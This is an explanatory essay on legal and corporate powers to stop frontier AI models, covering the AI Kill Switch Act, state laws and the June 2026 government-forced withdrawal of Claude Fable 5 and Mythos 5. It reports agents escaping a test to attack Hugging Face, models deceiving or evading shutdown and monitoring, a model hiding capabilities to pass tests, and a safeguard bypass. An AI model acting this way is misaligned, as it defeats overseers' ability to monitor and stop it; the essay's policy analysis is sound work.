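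On September 29, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes its commitments as voluntary, and Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027.

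The Accord is easier to check than an endorsement because it has fixed dates. By January, anyone can ask whether a company has hired its auditor. Auditors could also provide some of the trust missing from the first game if they were allowed to tell rivals or the government that a company had stopped. But none of the announced deadlines is for a rule about when a company must pause.

Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company had separately held back the general release of some finished models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.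 Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying it had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe a policy like Anthropic's would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. The delay does not contradict him, because no policy required it, but it is evidence against the idea that a company can never risk slowing down first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. However, one day's trading, less than two weeks after the shares were first listed, cannot show how much the delay will hurt the company, and a six-week delay uses up only part of a lead of a few months.

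The delay is a decision, not a commitment. Amodei said that it might last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", so when it ends depends on what the company's leaders believe then. They will make that judgment while their engineers wait to start and their rivals are still training models.

Amodei also wants the law to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would have the same form as the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, but it would bind every American developer, including those that preferred to race. In the game, enforcing it would raise *p* almost to 1 among American developers. It would not bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei says are mostly no more than 6 to 12 months behind.

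He has also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try this itself, but for only 14 days. The difference roughly shows how much more a company will ask of all companies than do alone. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

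## Stop powers in law and the conditions for restarting

Anthropic can end its six-week delay whenever its leaders are satisfied, because no one else has to agree. A law can give an outsider the power to compel a stop, and it can penalize a company for refusing. In the virus example, the three executives would then also have to convince an official who has no hospital contracts to lose. But officials can be persuaded too, so a law's resistance to persuasion depends heavily on which decisions it settles in advance and which it leaves officials to make after hearing from the company.

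Perez asks four questions about any stop power: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. These are easy to answer for an escalator, because anyone who sees a trapped rider knows enough to press the stop button and is allowed to. They are harder to answer for an AI model, which may run on several firms' servers at once. The evidence of danger may be a virology test, and the people who understand that test best usually work for the AI company.

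Perez checked 40 laws, standards and company policies against these questions and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for halting a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are among the 40, cover delaying or withholding a model but not halting one that customers already use. The survey leaves out general powers that a government can use against an AI company. In June 2026 the American government used one of those powers to force two models offline.

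### Stop powers in Europe and Asia

Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, must let a human overseer interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but no public authority may press that button. An organisation that uses such a system must suspend it if the organisation has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk. However, the organisation usually cannot inspect the model and relies on the maker's account. Perez calls such a trigger self-judging because a regulated party decides whether the condition for a stop exists.

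A general-purpose model like the one in the virus example would come under a separate power, which lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to use this power, so a company's best hope would be to persuade the Commission not to act.

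In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The demand does not depend on the company's judgement, but the company may refuse it for "good cause". Perez doubts that a power spread across the government would work in an emergency. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more completely than any other national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers must repair, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also order a suspension or recall.

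Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments have yet to negotiate whether the compact would oblige anyone to stop a system. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham wants such principles to come before a British AI law.

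### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on large AI developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes all three as transparency laws, which Anthropic supported, and argues that the risks now call for binding rules as well.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; do not retaliate against whistleblowers |
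| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required of such developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

Laws in California and New York require a company to report when its model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an authority within 24 hours. But neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model or specifies what officials should do with the report.

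California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. But a company may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The executives in the virus example could not legally ignore their promise to withdraw the model, but they could amend it that evening and publish their reasons a few weeks later. Having to publish reasons would still discourage the weakest excuses.

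Congress may override parts of these laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In November, one of its sponsors outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the federal government a power designed to stop AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. In late November it was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, but Lieu, newly elected to the House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of its term. A September draft in the Senate would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI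 laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce another kill switch bill that month, but there was no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

Lieu and Moran's bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to keep the technical means to stop a system from answering, cut off its users and shut it down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use those means.

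An incident is covered if the model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. It is also covered if the model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or behaved in an unintended way that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count.

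A failed quarterly virus test would therefore not be a covered incident. If the model later helped someone release a virus, the Secretary might have to wait for ten deaths before ordering a stop. The company's own promise, though weak, called for action before anyone was hurt.

The exclusion of tests also makes it unclear whether the bill would have covered one of the incidents that inspired it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a response to two recent incidents. In one, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have applied because the incident began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. The government could reply that the agents left the test when they attacked a real company. The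 other incident was the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June, after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Nobody had shown that this had caused any harm, so the bill probably would not have covered it.

| Part of the bill | What it settles in advance | What it leaves open to persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Means of stopping | The company must keep them ready | The detailed rules |
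| Trigger | Four kinds of incident, outside structured testing | Whether one has occurred |
| Order | The Secretary must consult two other officials | Whether to order anything, and what would be "proportionate" |
| Appeal | The order stays in force; silence for five days means refusal | Whether to grant the appeal |
| Penalty | At most $20 million a day for defying an order | The amount, after a hearing |
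| Restart | Nothing | When, and on what evidence |

The Secretary "may" order a stop but never has to. The model keeps running until the Secretary issues an order, so the company only needs to raise enough doubt to prevent one. Once an order is in place, the model stays off unless the Secretary acts. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. An official who is unsure or under pressure can therefore maintain the stop by not replying. Perez found a similar rule in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. A driver whose train set off a warning charge on the track had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger.

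The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill does not suspend the stop during the review, though the judges might be persuaded to do so.

The maximum fine is $20 million a day. A company only just covered by the bill, with $500 million a year from its model, would take in about $1.4 million a day and could not afford to refuse to stop. A company making a profit of $50 million a day could pay the full fine and still be better off than if it stopped. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would be harder to treat as a business expense. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the government would still rely on the company's cooperation, although the bill provides for audits and inspections to check compliance.

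Congress could make the Secretary's decision less open to persuasion by borrowing from the rule for failing banks. It could require the Secretary to order a stop within, say, three days of a covered incident or publish the reasons for not doing so.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that blocked potentially dangerous requests. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around the public model's safeguards and alerted the government.

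The two sides gave different accounts of what followed on June 12. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the government held hours of talks with Anthropic early that day but failed to get it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

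At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national, including those on its own staff, access to either model without a licence. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that the department backed the order with a threat of criminal charges. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

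The government had used a power meant for exports. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which tells a company that a particular activity needs an export licence. The legal website Just Security explains that the Commerce Department can send such notices privately and has often used them to restrict sales of chip technology to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Export-control experts quoted in a Reuters report in the Miami Herald doubted the authority, because customers use a model remotely and the company does not usually export it.

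Anthropic and the government also disputed the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had described only one narrow bypass, and only verbally. It argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without any bypass. Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. One official later told Axios that the government had run its own tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

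Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 alone did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the government disclosed no specific finding for outsiders to compare it with.

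On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On June 30, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

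Anthropic also promised the government early access to some future models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. Neither side published a list of conditions for the return, so outsiders cannot tell whether these promises helped secure it. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

The order shows how much a legal penalty can add to persuasion. If the official's account is correct, hours of persuasion had failed to get the model withdrawn, but it was withdrawn less than five hours after the letter. The stop then held for more than two weeks despite objections from the company and dozens of experts. However, it would have held just as well if the government had been wrong, because there was no published standard that anyone could use to challenge it.

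### When a stopped system may run again

A *restart condition* states what must be shown, and to whom, before a stopped system may run again. Without one, anyone who failed to prevent the stop can argue for reversing it. In some ways that is easier to argue, because customers are suffering every day and the stop, by working, keeps the danger out of sight.

Persuaders can also keep trying. Suppose a company asks every week to restart a dangerous model, and each request has a 5% chance of persuading the overseers. If the requests are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. If the company may apply only once a quarter, the chance falls to about 19%. Overseers could also refuse to consider a request that contains no new evidence.

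American stock exchanges avoid this problem by reopening 15 minutes after most halts, whether or not anyone asks them to. That works because the halt is meant to give traders time to think. A model that can help someone make a virus will be just as capable of it after a year offline, so a time limit makes sense only if somebody uses the time, for instance to run a second test.

Aviation regulators make a grounded aircraft's return depend on repairs. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. China and the European Union had already done so. The main fault turned out to be software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. The FAA set no return date in advance. It lifted its order in November 2020, but each aircraft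 still needed specified corrections "before further flight". Perez notes that the FAA did much the same in 2013, when batteries failed on two Boeing 787s, and allowed flights to resume only after airlines had modified the battery system by an approved method.

Boeing tried to persuade the government to let the 737 MAX fly. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump to vouch for the aircraft the day before the FAA grounded it. Later that year, Boeing publicly predicted that the FAA would approve the aircraft's return by the end of December. The head of the FAA told Muilenburg that this was unrealistic and raised the concern that Boeing's statements seemed designed to hurry the agency. Boeing's board removed Muilenburg in December, and the aircraft stayed grounded for almost another year. The FAA had its own engineers and test pilots, and a list of repairs it could check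 without relying on Boeing's assurances.

AI regulators would find such a list harder to write. Engineers could trace the crashes to particular software and correct it on every aircraft. But a classifier trained to block one bypass may not block the next, and a model trained to pass the virus test might only have learned to hide what it knows. The developer should therefore have to show that it has fixed the known fault, and the system should also have to pass a new test.

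In the virus example, the company could set its restart conditions on the day it published its promise. An outside evaluator would test the repaired model with questions that neither the company nor the model had seen, and would report the result of every attempt. A regulator, or trustees with their own technical staff, would decide whether the model met a pass mark set in advance. The head of sales could submit facts in writing, but the model could not submit a memo. If the model passed, it could return first to a few closely monitored hospitals, much as Mythos 5 returned to selected organisations before Fable 5 returned to the public.

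When the evidence is unclear, the decision to restart, like the decision to stop, depends on who bears the burden of proof. The company should bear it, because a failed test is some evidence of danger and the company knows the most about its model. But when dangerous models are rare, most alarms are false, and requiring complete proof of safety would keep many harmless models off indefinitely. The FAA did not require Boeing to prove that the 737 MAX would never crash again. Similarly, the company should have to show either that the alarm was false or that the repaired model passes the new test. The regulator should have to answer by a fixed date. If the regulator misses that date, the model should stay off, but the company should be able to ask a court to compel an answer.

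A stop order also needs rules for the system while it is off. Perez describes an oil train that its engineer parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in 2013. The engine caught fire that night, and firefighters shut it down, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canada then issued rules for securing parked trains.

A withdrawn AI model still exists on the company's servers, where staff might keep using it or a thief might copy it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the model's weights after a stop. Investigators need the weights, but the bill does not specify who else may use them.

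### When officials misuse the power to stop

A government that can switch off a company's main product can also use that power to punish a critic or help a favourite. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, pointed out that Anthropic was already in litigation with the Trump administration when its models went offline, and that the government had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, then forced it offline within 24 hours of a complaint from another company. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that personality clashes had played a part, and that officials accused Anthropic of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. These reports don't prove that the security concern was a pretext, but because the government gave no public reasons, suspicious observers had no way to rule it out.

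*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's broader criticism that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. Rasser likewise objects in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the country has neither a trusted way to evaluate such risks nor milder remedies. If the law had let the government require a new classifier within a week, for example, officials might not have needed to take the whole model offline.

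Two days before the order, Amodei had proposed giving the government the power to block or reverse releases, modelled on the FAA's. It would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Officials would have to act on an outside evaluator's assessment, under safeguards against political favouritism. A narrow list makes it harder to use the power as a pretext, but it also lets companies argue that a particular danger is not on the list.

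Courts can also restrain officials, but judges can be persuaded too. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. Drilling-service companies sued, and a judge blocked the ban because the department had treated every rig as equally dangerous. The department then withdrew the ban and issued a second one with much the same effect. An appeals court later ruled that the second ban had not violated the judge's order. A stop order for AI is more likely to survive such a challenge if it names a particular model and the test that model failed.

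Perez recommends that an emergency stop order state its reasons, name the conditions for resuming, give the company prompt access to review, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. An expiry date protects a company from an official who never gets around to lifting an order. But it also means the model can restart if the government does nothing, so a company could escape the order by delaying.

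The law could let an official stop a model at once for up to two weeks. The order would lapse unless a separate body confirmed within that time that the tripwire had fired. After confirmation, the model would stay off until it met the restart conditions. The company would then gain nothing from delay, and an official with a grudge would have to convince the second body to keep the model off for longer than two weeks.
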